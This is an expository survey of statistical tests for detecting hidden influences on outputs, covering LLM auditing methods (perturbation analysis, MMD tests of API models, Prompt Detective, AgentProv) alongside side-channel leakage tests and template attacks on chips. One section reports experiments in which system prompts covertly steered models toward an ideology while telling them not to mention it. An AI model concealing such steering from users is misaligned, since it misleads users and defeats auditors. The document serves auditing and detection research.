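Rauba and colleagues use the similarity between answers, rather than a reader's scores, in a procedure they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. They want to ignore differences in wording that don't change the meaning, as between "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy".

The auditor collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The auditor scores the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. This produces two sets of scores, one for pairs of answers to the original prompt and one for pairs with one answer to each prompt. With ten answers to each prompt, the sets contain 45 and 100 scores.

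Next, the auditor measures how far apart the two sets are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches a fixed maximum when they don't overlap. Finally, the auditor runs a permutation test, which shuffles the answers, rebuilds both sets and recalculates the divergence. The test shuffles answers rather than similarity scores because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not exchangeable.

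In their first case study, they gave nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to make little difference and four non-medical roles (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the AI conference NeurIPS) to change the answers. Across GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests of medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while five of the eight tests of non-medical roles were. The smaller models did not follow this pattern. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for three medical roles and for none of the non-medical ones.

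For GPT-4, the robot role produced a divergence of 0.15, lower than any medical role. That instruction is unlikely to have really had less effect than "Act as a doctor", so either the similarity scores missed the change or the sample was too small. In the two larger models, the medical roles had divergences of 0.17 to 0.25 that were not significant. Two finite samples always differ somewhat, so the size of the divergence means little without the p-value.

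Another case study is closer to a test for hidden conditioning. The models recommended treatment for patients at risk of heart disease, and the researchers altered either details that should matter, such as cholesterol, or details that should not, such as the patient's name. They counted how often the test reported a change for each kind of detail. Phi-3 was the best model when the researchers tolerated a 1% rate of unwanted changes, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5%.

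Rauba and colleagues warn that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only "no detectable semantic shift under *s*", where *s* is the similarity function. Results in their appendix depend heavily on that function. With OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly. With each of three other embedding models, all eight roles did. Keeping ada-002 but replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with energy distance, another measure of the gap between distributions, also made all eight significant. The researchers stress that the comedian and child roles usually had the largest effects whatever the method, which is reassuring about large effects. But an auditor testing whether "Act as a doctor" changes the answers would get opposite results from different embeddings.

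Long prompts also made changes harder to detect. The comedian role had a significant effect in prompts of 200, 300, 500 and 700 tokens, but no role had one at 800 or 900.

*Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) describes a more basic limit. Two different texts can have the same embedding, and no test that uses only the embeddings can tell them apart. Embeddings can still be useful. In the paper's experiment on oncology notes, tests on embedded text detected a real difference in about 83% of trials with 1,500 samples, and their false positive rate was just under 6%.

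### String kernels

Gao and colleagues compare the tokens directly, without embeddings. Many companies sell access to the same open model, and some save money by quantising it (storing its weights less precisely). Others may add a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. Customers often don't know about these changes, so the researchers test whether a company's version produces the same distribution of answers as the original.

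They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions computed from similarities between samples. A kernel k is a function that gives the similarity of two answers. If x and x′ are independent answers from one model, and y and y′ are independent answers from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. MMD is large when answers from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's answers. The researchers compare only answers to the same prompt, so differences between topics don't enter the calculation. To find out how large a value chance alone produces, they repeatedly drew two samples from the original model. A permutation test, which needs no extra answers, gave similar power.

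Counting exact repeats is also an MMD test, with a kernel that equals 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues got better results from a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token (a measure related to the Hamming distance). If each word is a token, "See a doctor today" and "See a lawyer today" match in three of four positions, so this kernel registers their partial similarity, while the exact-match kernel equals 0.

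This brings back the alignment problem from power traces. "Please see a doctor today" has no matches with "See a doctor today" because the extra word shifts every later word by one position. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, which allows for insertions and deletions, but it detected changes to Llama 3 8B in only 14% to 16% of trials. Its value falls so steeply with each edit that it is almost zero unless two answers are nearly identical, so it may fail for the same reason as the exact-match kernel.

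The Hamming kernel also misses some differences no matter how much data is collected, because the resulting MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might answer two questions with "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while a second model answers "yes, no" or "no, yes" equally often. Each model says "yes" half the time at both positions, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero, although the models never give the same pair of answers. Splitting a secret bit into two masked shares hides it from a comparison of averages in the same way.

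Despite this, the test worked well on most of the changes that Gao and colleagues studied. They asked five models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in several languages, using up to 50 tokens per answer. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median power across quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4% at a 5% threshold. Results varied widely between models. The test detected weights stored in 8 bits in every trial for Llama 3 70B but in only 8% of trials for Llama 3.1 8B.

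The test was also weak against fp16, a format that uses 16 bits per weight instead of 32. Its power rose only slowly with more answers, while other tests, including the exact-match one, eventually reached full power. The Hamming kernel's advantage in small samples came with less sensitivity to whatever distinguishes these two versions.

Longer answers reduce the power of all these tests, though the Hamming test lost less than the exact-match test as answers grew from 1 to 50 tokens. Companies often return plain text instead of tokens, which forces the auditor to compare characters, and 50 tokens can become as many as 1,000 characters. For Llama 3 8B, the switch cost a good deal of power, and collecting five times as many answers restored it:

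| Change to the model | Tokens, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 50 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 79% | 30% | 96% |

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial versions of Llama models from nine companies and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

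All these experiments give the same prompts to two models. None keeps the model fixed and changes a hidden variable in the prompt, so the 77.4% is not an estimate of how often the test would detect the influence of a user's name. A watermark affects word choice throughout every answer, whereas a name might alter one recommendation in a few answers.

### Why power falls as dimension grows

The loss of power on longer strings is one case of a general problem with kernel tests, which can lose power in high dimensions, meaning on data with many numbers per observation. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) disputes the belief that such tests work well on this kind of data. The belief came partly from a correct theorem that the error in estimating MMD shrinks with sample size at a rate that doesn't depend on the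 dimension. But a test has to distinguish the true MMD from zero, which gets harder if the true MMD shrinks faster than the error as the dimension grows.

One of their examples shows why this happens. Each observation is d independent numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups differ only in the first number, which averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other. When d is 1, the average squared distance between two observations is 2 within a group and 3 between groups. When d is 1,000, the averages are 2,000 and 2,001, and individual squared distances vary by about 89 either way. The first number is as informative as before, but a kernel that uses the overall distance mixes it with 999 numbers of pure noise.

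Earlier simulations sometimes shifted every number by 1. The average squared distance between groups is then 3,000 instead of 2,001, so the task gets easier as the dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues consider that comparison unfair. They propose holding constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much information the data contain for telling the two distributions apart. Under that rule, power fell with dimension at every kernel setting they tried. Permutation testing controls false positives but can't recover a difference that the statistic obscures.

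Later work was more encouraging for data that have many coordinates but lie close to a surface with few dimensions. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) proved that the power of a kernel test on such data depends on the dimension of the surface, not the number of coordinates.

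If text embeddings lie near such a surface, their thousands of coordinates matter less, but the dimension of the surface, d, still matters a great deal. For the smoothest distributions that Cheng and Xie consider, their formula implies that detecting a squared difference half as large requires 2^((d+8)/4) times as many samples, which is 16 times as many for d = 8 and 4,096 times as many for d = 40.

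In *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Gao and Shao (2021) divide MMD by an estimate of its variability, much as a t-test divides a difference by its standard error. They prove that the result approaches a bell curve under the null hypothesis as both the dimension and the sample sizes grow, and show that the test can detect differences in moderately high dimensions. This tempers the pessimism of Reddi and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because power still depends on the kind of difference.

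*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) identifies one kind of dependence that a related test, based on distance correlation, misses. When there are few dimensions, the test can detect both curved and straight-line relationships between variables. In high dimensions, it does no better than chance when the relationship is curved and the individual components are uncorrelated.

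A kernel can also be learned from the data. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network on part of the sample to find features that separate the groups, then run the MMD test on the rest. If they tested on the training data, chance patterns the network had learned could be mistaken for real differences. They also proved that training a classifier to tell the groups apart and checking its accuracy is almost a special case of an MMD test, which connects these methods with trained decoders.

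### Average embeddings

Prompt Detective, a method from Levin et al. (2025), simplifies the answers much further. It was originally meant to detect whether someone had copied a company's system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) uses it to detect whether a provider has secretly steered a model towards an ideology.

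The auditor asks the model the same questions several times under each of two system prompts and converts every answer to an embedding. The test statistic is the cosine similarity between the two prompts' average embeddings. A permutation test then shuffles each question's answers between the two groups and counts how often the shuffled averages are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. Because the shuffling stays within each question, differences between topics can't be mistaken for an effect of the system prompt.

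This design is closer to a test for hidden conditioning than Model Equality Testing is, because the model stays the same and only its hidden instructions change. In one experiment, the researchers altered the system prompts to describe the model as sympathetic to a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, and to instruct it to let this view influence its answers without mentioning it. They asked five general questions, for example about economic inequality and about what schools should teach. They also ran controls in which both system prompts were identical.

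| Hidden instruction | Model | Changes detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
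| Conservative Christian worldview | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Altogether, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls, or 2.6%, at a threshold of 5%. The Grok result is narrower than the others because Kröger and Barkett altered Grok's real system prompt by hand in a single way. The 37 detections show only that the test reliably finds that alteration.

These numbers also don't show that the test detected ideology. The altered prompts contained extra instructions while the controls were unchanged, so the design doesn't show how often an ideologically neutral instruction would have triggered the test. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem and mention that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift.

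Averaging hides some differences. If a model gave balanced answers under one prompt and equal numbers of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing answers under another, the average embeddings could be nearly the same. Averaging over five questions also shrinks a large change in the answers to one question when the answers to the other four don't change.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a statistic that doesn't rely on averages. It counts the points in a reference group whose nearest neighbour, among all points from both groups, is also in the reference group. With 100 points in each group and no real difference between them, the paper's formula gives an expected count of 100 × 99/199, or about 50. A much higher count means that the reference points cluster together. The paper proves that, with enough data, the statistic detects any difference between two continuous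 distributions, including a difference in spread. It applies the statistic to detecting machine-written text and unsupported statements, not hidden variables in prompts.

### Choices instead of words

An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by examining a model's actions instead of its text. AI agents act by calling tools, such as a calendar or an email program, and some services show outsiders only those calls. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice of tool to check whether a company is running the model it advertises.

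The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with several tools that would work equally well, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry. Each model attempted every task 50 times. They randomised the order of the tools and matched the length of their descriptions, so that neither could determine the choice. The test adds up the squared differences between two models' choice frequencies, and a permutation test within each task sets the threshold.

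This test is mathematically the same as the exact-match MMD that did badly on text. It works on tool choices because each task has only about four to six possible outcomes, so 50 attempts contain plenty of repeats. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models and never found a difference between two samples from the same model. With 5 attempts per task instead of 50, it distinguished only 66% of the pairs. The test statistic is a sum of one term per task, so the terms also show which tasks two models differ on most.

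Partial changes are harder to detect. When a simulated service answered some requests with GPT-4o and the rest with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the test detected the substitution if GPT-4o handled at most 40% of requests, but not if it handled 50%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a system prompt without changing the model. They gave each of five small models three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and AgentProv in one. Wang and colleagues count all of these as false positives, since the model had not changed.

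In a test for hidden conditioning, however, the ten rejections may be correct, because the prompts did differ and could have influenced the text. The 14 comparisons that AgentProv passed show only that it found no change in the choice of tools. A model could choose the same email program for two users but write a colder email for one of them.

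## Measuring the dependence in bits

A t value grows with the number of traces and an MMD depends on the kernel, so neither measures the size of a dependence well. Mutual information has a fixed scale, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it covers every form of dependence, including those that leave the averages unchanged. But the evaluator has to estimate whole distributions, which takes more data than estimating two averages.

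### A two-by-two example

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about X when someone learns Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

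where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains.

Suppose an auditor puts one of two names in a prompt, each half the time, and the model either recommends hiring a lawyer or doesn't, with these probabilities:

| | Recommends a lawyer | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Second name | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Someone guessing the name starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After reading the answer, they can guess with 75% confidence, which leaves 0.81 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.19 bits.

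An equivalent formula works cell by cell:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

If the name made no difference, every cell would contain 0.25. Two cells contain 1.5 times that and two contain half of it, so the sum is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, which is again 0.19.

Measuring mutual information reveals the masked-bit leak from the t-test section. A t-test on the raw readings missed it because the averages were identical for both values of the secret, but each reading determines the secret, so the mutual information is one full bit.

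A dependence that matters in practice can be tiny in bits, because bits measure how much an observer can learn, which may have little to do with how much harm the dependence causes. CrowdStrike's rates of insecure code were 19% without political triggers and 27.2% for the industrial control system in Tibet. If half the prompts are of each kind, the mutual information between the prompt and the security of the code is 0.007 bits. An observer who knows whether one program is secure therefore learns almost nothing about whether the prompt mentioned Tibet, but insecure code is over 40% more likely when it does.

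### Why small samples exaggerate

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to replace the probabilities in the formula with observed frequencies. The result tends to be too high. Even if the name has no influence, a sample will rarely divide exactly evenly, and any unevenness raises the estimate.

*Does My Device Leak Information?* (Mather, Oswald and colleagues, 2013) gives this bias as (I − 1)(J − 1)/2n, where I and J are the numbers of values the two variables can take and n is the number of samples. The formula uses natural logarithms, so we multiply by 1.44 to get bits. For a two-by-two table with 20 answers per name, the bias is about 0.018 bits, more than twice the dependence in CrowdStrike's figures.

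An evaluator can subtract the expected bias, but this works well only if the bias is small. Mather and colleagues advise collecting more traces than the number of possible key values times the number of possible power readings. For one byte of a key and 256 possible readings, that is more than 65,536 traces. They also note that no unbiased estimator of mutual information exists, and that every estimator's performance depends on the structure of the data.

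Free text is an extreme case. Suppose an auditor collects 100 long answers for each of two names and no two answers are identical. Each answer then occurs with only one name, so the simple estimate is the full 1 bit whether or not the name had any influence. Every shuffle of the labels also gives 1 bit, so a permutation test would prevent a false positive but couldn't detect a real dependence.

### From attacking chips to testing them

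Attackers can tolerate some bias because they only need to rank key guesses. In *Mutual Information Analysis* (2008), Gierlichs, Batina and colleagues introduced an attack that ranks guesses by estimated mutual information. As in the earlier smart card attack, the attacker sorts the traces by the value that each guess predicts, but then makes a histogram of each group's power readings instead of comparing averages. The attacker uses the histograms to estimate the mutual information between prediction and reading, and picks the guess with the highest estimate. The bias is similar for all the guesses, so it has little effect on their order.

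In a mutual information attack, the attacker doesn't need to know how power use depends on the data. Gierlichs and colleagues demonstrated this advantage on a microcontroller built in dual-rail precharge logic. This design represents each bit by a pair of wires, exactly one of which switches in each cycle, so the number of switching wires is always the same, but small electrical differences between the wires still leak information. The researchers collected 100,000 traces of a table lookup from the DES cipher. The mutual information attack identified the key from these traces, while a standard attack that assumed power use rises in proportion to the number of 1s failed.

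The attacker still has to choose how to sort the traces, and some choices are useless. The AES lookup table never gives the same output for two different inputs, so if the attacker sorts by the whole output byte, every key guess produces the same groups with different labels, and all the guesses have the same mutual information. Sorting by seven of the eight output bits avoids this. Gierlichs and colleagues concede that relying on so few assumptions can make the attack less efficient.

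A leakage test has to show whether a single estimate differs from zero, so it can't rely on ranking. Chothia and Guha designed one in *A Statistical Test for Information Leaks Using Continuous Mutual Information* (2011). They place a small smooth bump at each reading and add up the bumps to get a curve for each value of the secret. They avoid histograms because a histogram treats two readings in neighbouring bins as no more alike than two at opposite ends of the scale. They calculate the mutual information from the curves and get a p-value from a permutation test. The shuffled data have the same upward bias as the real data, so the test allows for it.

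The test was developed to fix a flaw in electronic passports, whose chips communicate by radio. An eavesdropper could record a message sent to one passport and replay it to any passport nearby. A different passport would reject the message at once because the authentication code didn't match. The original passport would accept the code, decrypt the message and then reject it, which took slightly longer. The delay revealed whether a passport was the original one, which is at most 1 bit of information.

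A simple repair is to add a fixed delay to the faster rejections. Chothia and Guha calculated what this would do to the response times they had recorded, which numbered 500 for each case, or 1,000 for the British passport:

| Passport | Bits before the repair | Bits after | p-value after | p-value after, Anderson-Darling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.954 | 0.094 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
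| Irish | 1.000 | 0.049 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| German | 0.984 | 0.031 | below 0.001 | 0.302 |
| Greek | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.367 |

The delay removed most but not all of the leak. The Anderson-Darling test and three other standard tests did not detect the remaining German leak. Chothia and Guha collected two more sets of German data, and again only the mutual information test detected the leak. Rounding the times and using the version of mutual information for discrete data also failed to detect it. The Greek estimate of 0.018 bits may be only bias, which is why an estimate needs a p-value.

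They then reprogrammed a passport chip to decrypt every message, even if the authentication code was wrong. In 500 samples, the test found no evidence of a leak (p = 0.486). But the same chip failed the test when the hidden variable was which passport had replied. When they mixed it with passports from five other countries, the estimated leak was 2.33 bits, because response times differ between countries.

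Another of their examples shows the upward bias. They simulated a smart card's power use from published figures, with ten readings for each of the 256 possible values of a secret byte, and estimated the leak at 2.65 bits. The simulated power use depended only on the number of 1s in the byte. For random bytes, that number has an entropy of 2.54 bits, so the true leak can't be larger than that, and the estimate is at least 0.1 bits too high.

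### The cost in samples

Mather and colleagues compared Welch's t-test with two tests based on mutual information, one using smooth curves, as Chothia and Guha do, and one using histograms. Experiments on real chips can't show which test is best, because nobody knows for certain which moments in a trace leak. They therefore simulated five kinds of leak at many noise levels and measured how many traces each test needed to reach 80% power.

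In four of the simulations, the data changed the average power use. The t-test generally needed the fewest traces to detect these leaks, and the smooth-curve test needed only slightly more. One exception was a chip whose power use changed only when an intermediate value was zero. This leak is small, and the smooth-curve test detected it with fewer traces than the t-test when there was a lot of noise. In the fifth simulation, the data changed only the variance of the power use, which the t-test cannot detect. The smooth-curve test needed few traces to detect this leak unless the noise was strong.

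The histogram test did much worse. When power use depended on the number of 1s and the noise was more than eight times as strong as the signal, the test could not reach 80% statistical power even with 192,000 traces.

Measurements on two real devices agreed with this ranking. On an AES circuit, with 79,360 traces, the t-test and the smooth-curve test flagged the same ten groups of moments, and the histogram test found nothing. A template attack at those moments succeeded, which confirmed that the leak was real.

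The comparison slightly favours the t-test, because Mather and colleagues reported its results for whichever bit leaked most. An evaluator doesn't know that bit in advance and has to repeat the test for every bit of every intermediate value, whereas the mutual information tests run once for each byte of the key. However, the smooth-curve test would have taken about a month on one processor for 80,000 traces of 50,000 readings each, with 1,000 shuffles. Two graphics cards reduced this to 14 hours, while the t-test took less than 30 minutes.

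These results are consistent with those of Chothia and Guha, whose test outperformed four other tests in almost all their simulations. It did worse only when the two distributions differed in their means alone, which is the kind of difference a t-test measures. Mutual information may help an evaluator a lot if they don't know what form the leak will take, but it adds little if they expect a shift in the average.

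### What a particular observer can extract

Mutual information describes an ideal observer who knows exactly how likely each measurement is for each value of the secret. A real evaluator has only a leakage model, which is an estimate of those probabilities. Perceived information measures how much someone can learn with a given leakage model. Durvaux, Standaert and Veyrat-Charvillon use it in *How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?* (2014). In simplified form, it is

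PI = H(S) − average of [−log₂ P_model(s | trace)]

where s is the true value of the secret S for each trace, and the average is over real traces from the chip. The term in brackets is small when the leakage model gives the true secret a high probability, and very large when it confidently favours a wrong one.

In the lawyer example, each answer points to the right name 75% of the time. A reader who knows this has a perceived information of 0.19 bits, which equals the mutual information. A reader who puts the figure at 60% gets 0.12 bits. A reader who puts it at 99% gets −0.67 bits, and would do better to ignore the answers and assume both names are equally likely.

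Apart from sampling error, a leakage model's perceived information cannot exceed the mutual information, so it is a lower bound on the leak. The simple estimate from frequencies tends to be too high. The lower bound holds only if the evaluator tests the leakage model on traces not used to build it. Durvaux and colleagues split their traces into ten parts, built the leakage model from nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

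Perceived information can fall short of mutual information for two reasons. Estimation error occurs when there are too few traces to determine the leakage model's parameters, and more traces reduce it. Assumption error occurs when the leakage model has the wrong form, for example if it assumes noise follows a bell curve when it doesn't. More traces do not remove that error.

Durvaux and colleagues studied both errors by comparing two leakage models on 256,000 traces of an AES microcontroller, 1,000 for each value of one input byte combined with one key byte. Gaussian templates estimate a separate mean and variance for each of the 256 values. A regression model estimates only 17 coefficients, based on the lookup table's input and output bits, and assumes the same noise variance for every value. The regression needed fewer traces to give a stable result. But at the most informative moment in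 the trace, its perceived information was lower than that of the templates, which suggests that its assumptions were too simple.

To check the assumptions directly, an evaluator would have to compare the leakage model with the chip's true distribution, which nobody knows. Durvaux and colleagues compare it with samples instead:

1. They generate artificial readings from the leakage model and record the differences between pairs of them.
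2. They record the differences between artificial readings and real ones. If the leakage model is right, these should have the same distribution as the first set.
3. They measure the gap between the two distributions.
4. They calculate how large a gap would arise by chance from the same number of readings if the leakage model were correct. A gap much larger than this indicates an assumption error.

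As the number of traces grew, this check exposed assumption errors in the regression model for some of the 256 values. It found none in the Gaussian templates, even with all the traces. Durvaux and colleagues conclude that the templates extract nearly all the available information from this chip.

The certificate applies only to the number of traces collected. With enough traces, most leakage models will turn out to be wrong in some respect. Durvaux and colleagues also concluded that the point at which an error becomes detectable can't be converted into a limit on the bits lost. In practice, if a laboratory can't detect an assumption error with the traces it has, a more refined leakage model is unlikely to improve an attack that uses the same number of traces.

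### From bits to the number of measurements

Mutual information also limits how quickly an attack can succeed. *Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, 2019) proves that reaching any given success rate requires a minimum number of measurements, which depends on the mutual information between the traces and the key. This minimum applies to every attack, even one by someone who knows the device as well as possible.

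In the simplest case, the secret has two equally likely values. Fano's inequality implies that anyone who identifies such a secret correctly 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about it. Since m independent measurements provide at most m times the mutual information of one measurement, an attacker needs at least 0.92/I measurements to reach that accuracy, where I is the mutual information per measurement.

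For the passports with a fixed delay, Chothia and Guha's leakage estimates imply minimums of 10 replies for the British passport, 19 for the Irish and 30 for the German. They judged that the delay would force an attacker to collect dozens of messages instead of three. Their estimates probably overstate the leakage, so the true minimums are probably higher. With CrowdStrike's figures, someone who knew only which programs were secure would need at least 134 programs to tell the two kinds of prompt apart this reliably.

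These are minimums, and a real attack may need many more measurements. Later work extends the approach to attackers who only narrow down the possible keys. *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks* (Béguinot and Rioul, 2025) uses mutual information to bound the true key's position in an attacker's ranked list of guesses. Certification laboratories can use this short formula when estimating the position directly would take too long.

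### Counting protected bits in a classifier

Researchers can also measure discrimination in bits by treating protected attributes as the secret data. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) define quantitative individual discrimination as the number of bits of a person's protected attributes, such as sex, race and age, that affect a neural network's output.

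The calculation runs the network on every combination of protected attributes while keeping the person's other details fixed. Combinations that give nearly the same score form a group. In the paper's example, two sexes, two races and four age bands make 16 combinations, or 4 bits. The network uses 0 bits if all 16 give the same score, and all 4 bits if they give 16 different scores. If only age matters and each band gives a different score, there are four groups of four and the network uses 2 bits.

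The result can depend on which kind of entropy the auditor uses. If the 16 combinations fall into groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, ordinary (Shannon) entropy gives 1.875 bits, less than the 2 bits for the four equal groups. Min-entropy gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is more than for the equal groups. Min-entropy measures how much the output improves an observer's chance of guessing the protected attributes in a single try, and each doubling of that chance counts as 1 bit.

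Teuber and Beckert explain this measure with a password checker. There are three equally likely passwords, and an attacker may test one. If it is wrong, two remain. The test raises the attacker's overall chance of naming the right password from one third to two thirds, which is 1 bit of min-entropy. Shannon entropy drops slightly less, by 0.92 bits.

Monjezi and colleagues built a tool called DICE that searches for people whose protected attributes have the greatest effect. They applied it to ten small networks, each trained on a different table of data, and ran each search for an hour. Scores within 0.025 of each other counted as the same, which limits the possible number of groups to about 40. The table gives the results in bits:

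| Dataset | Protected attributes | Maximum possible | Min-entropy | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex, race, age | 5.3 | 4.05 | 2.64 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Sex, race, age | 3.6 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| German credit | Sex, age | 4.0 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Credit default | Sex, age | 3.6 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Heart disease | Sex, age | 3.8 | 2.31 | 1.80 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 3.2 | 2.25 | 1.98 |
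| Diabetes | Age | 3.3 | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| Student performance | Sex, age | 4.0 | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| Medical expenditure, MEPS15 | Sex, race, age | 5.2 | 2.61 | 1.62 |
| Medical expenditure, MEPS16 | Sex, race, age | 5.2 | 2.21 | 1.52 |

By min-entropy, the census network used the largest share of the available information (76%) and the German credit network the smallest (40%). These figures appear to be averages over the cases the search produced, since six of the 230,593 census cases reached the full 5.3 bits. A developer could start with those six, which a test that only reports whether discrimination exists would not single out.

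The researchers also looked for individual neurons that contributed to the effect. In the census network, forcing one neuron on or off reduced the number of distinct groups by about 20% and accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The search is designed to find bad cases, so the numbers don't describe how the networks treat a typical person. A high number of bits also doesn't mean the decision changes, because the method groups people by score, and several different scores can fall on the same side of the loan threshold. Monjezi and colleagues add that some of the invented people may be unrealistic, such as a married person who is too young to marry, and these cases can exaggerate the discrimination.

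All ten networks are classifiers that read a row of a table and return a score. Because each network always gives the same score for the same input, the auditor can run every combination of protected attributes and count the groups, without estimating any probabilities. With a language model that samples its answers, the auditor has to estimate how likely each answer is for each value of the hidden variable, which is much harder.

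### Why long answers are hard to measure

Estimating those probabilities gets harder as the measurements get longer. Chothia and Guha point out that no estimator of mutual information has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all distributions. They proved a good rate for their own method only when the secret is a single bit, the measurement is one number within a limited range, and there is no leak. Gupta, Ramaswamy and colleagues write in *Automated Information Leakage Detection* that the data needed to estimate mutual information grow very quickly with the number of measured quantities, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2025) write that recent estimators converge faster but still have difficulty in high dimensions.

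David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a more general limit in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020). If a method gives a reliable lower bound on mutual information for every distribution, that bound can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples, however large the true mutual information is.

Suppose, for example, that a device reveals its whole secret every time, the secrets are random, and an observer sees 1,000 of them without a repeat. The secrets may come from an enormous pool, but a pool of only five million would also produce no repeats in 1,000 draws about 90% of the time. Five million equally likely secrets have an entropy of about 22 bits, so the observer can't safely claim that the leak is much larger than that.

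This limit is less of a problem for someone testing a language model. With two names, the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit anyway. The tester also chooses the hidden variable, so they know its entropy without estimating it. If a reader can recover random 128-bit secrets from 1,000 fresh answers, the leak is far larger than 22 bits.

A small dependence in long answers is harder to measure. Perceived information gives a lower bound here too, but how tight the bound is depends on the leakage model. A result near zero may mean that the name has almost no influence on the answers, or that the leakage model misses the features of the text that the name affects.

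## Training a reader to recover the hidden variable

An evaluator who runs a t-test or estimates mutual information has to decide beforehand how to compare the measurements. The evaluator can instead train a program to learn what to look for from measurements labelled with the secret that produced them, then test whether it predicts the secret behind new measurements. If its predictions beat chance, the measurements depend on the secret.

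Hardware researchers built readers, programs that recover a hidden variable, to attack chips and later to test them. Two studies from 2026 use readers to find secrets in text, but only one of them trains its reader.

### Template attacks

In *Template Attacks* (2002), Chari, Rao and Rohatgi set out to find a key from a single trace. Their main target was RC4, a cipher that uses the key to scramble a table of 256 bytes before encrypting anything. A well-designed system seldom repeats this step with the same key, so an attacker can't average thousands of traces to reduce the noise that hides the key. In one comparison, two traces recorded with the same key differed more than two recorded with different keys.

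The researchers' solution was to describe the noise precisely instead of averaging it away. For this, the attacker needs a second device, identical to the target, that will run with any key the attacker chooses. In the learning phase, the attacker studies a small part of the key, such as one byte:

1. Record many traces, typically 1,000, for each possible value of the byte.
2. Average the traces for each value.
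3. Compare the averages and keep only the moments at which they differ most.
4. Subtract the average from each trace at those moments, which leaves the noise. Calculate the variance of the noise at each moment and its covariance for each pair of moments, which shows how far the two rise and fall together.

The averages M and the table of variances and covariances Σ make up the template for that value.

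In the matching phase, the attacker records one trace from the target and compares it with every template. Subtracting a template's averages from the trace leaves n, the noise that must have occurred if that template's value is the right one. A bell curve extended to N moments gives the probability density of this noise:

p(n) = exp(−½ nᵀΣ⁻¹n) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σ|)

The term nᵀΣ⁻¹n measures how far the trace is from the averages, allowing for how much each moment normally varies and which moments vary together. |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The attacker picks the value whose template gives the highest result.

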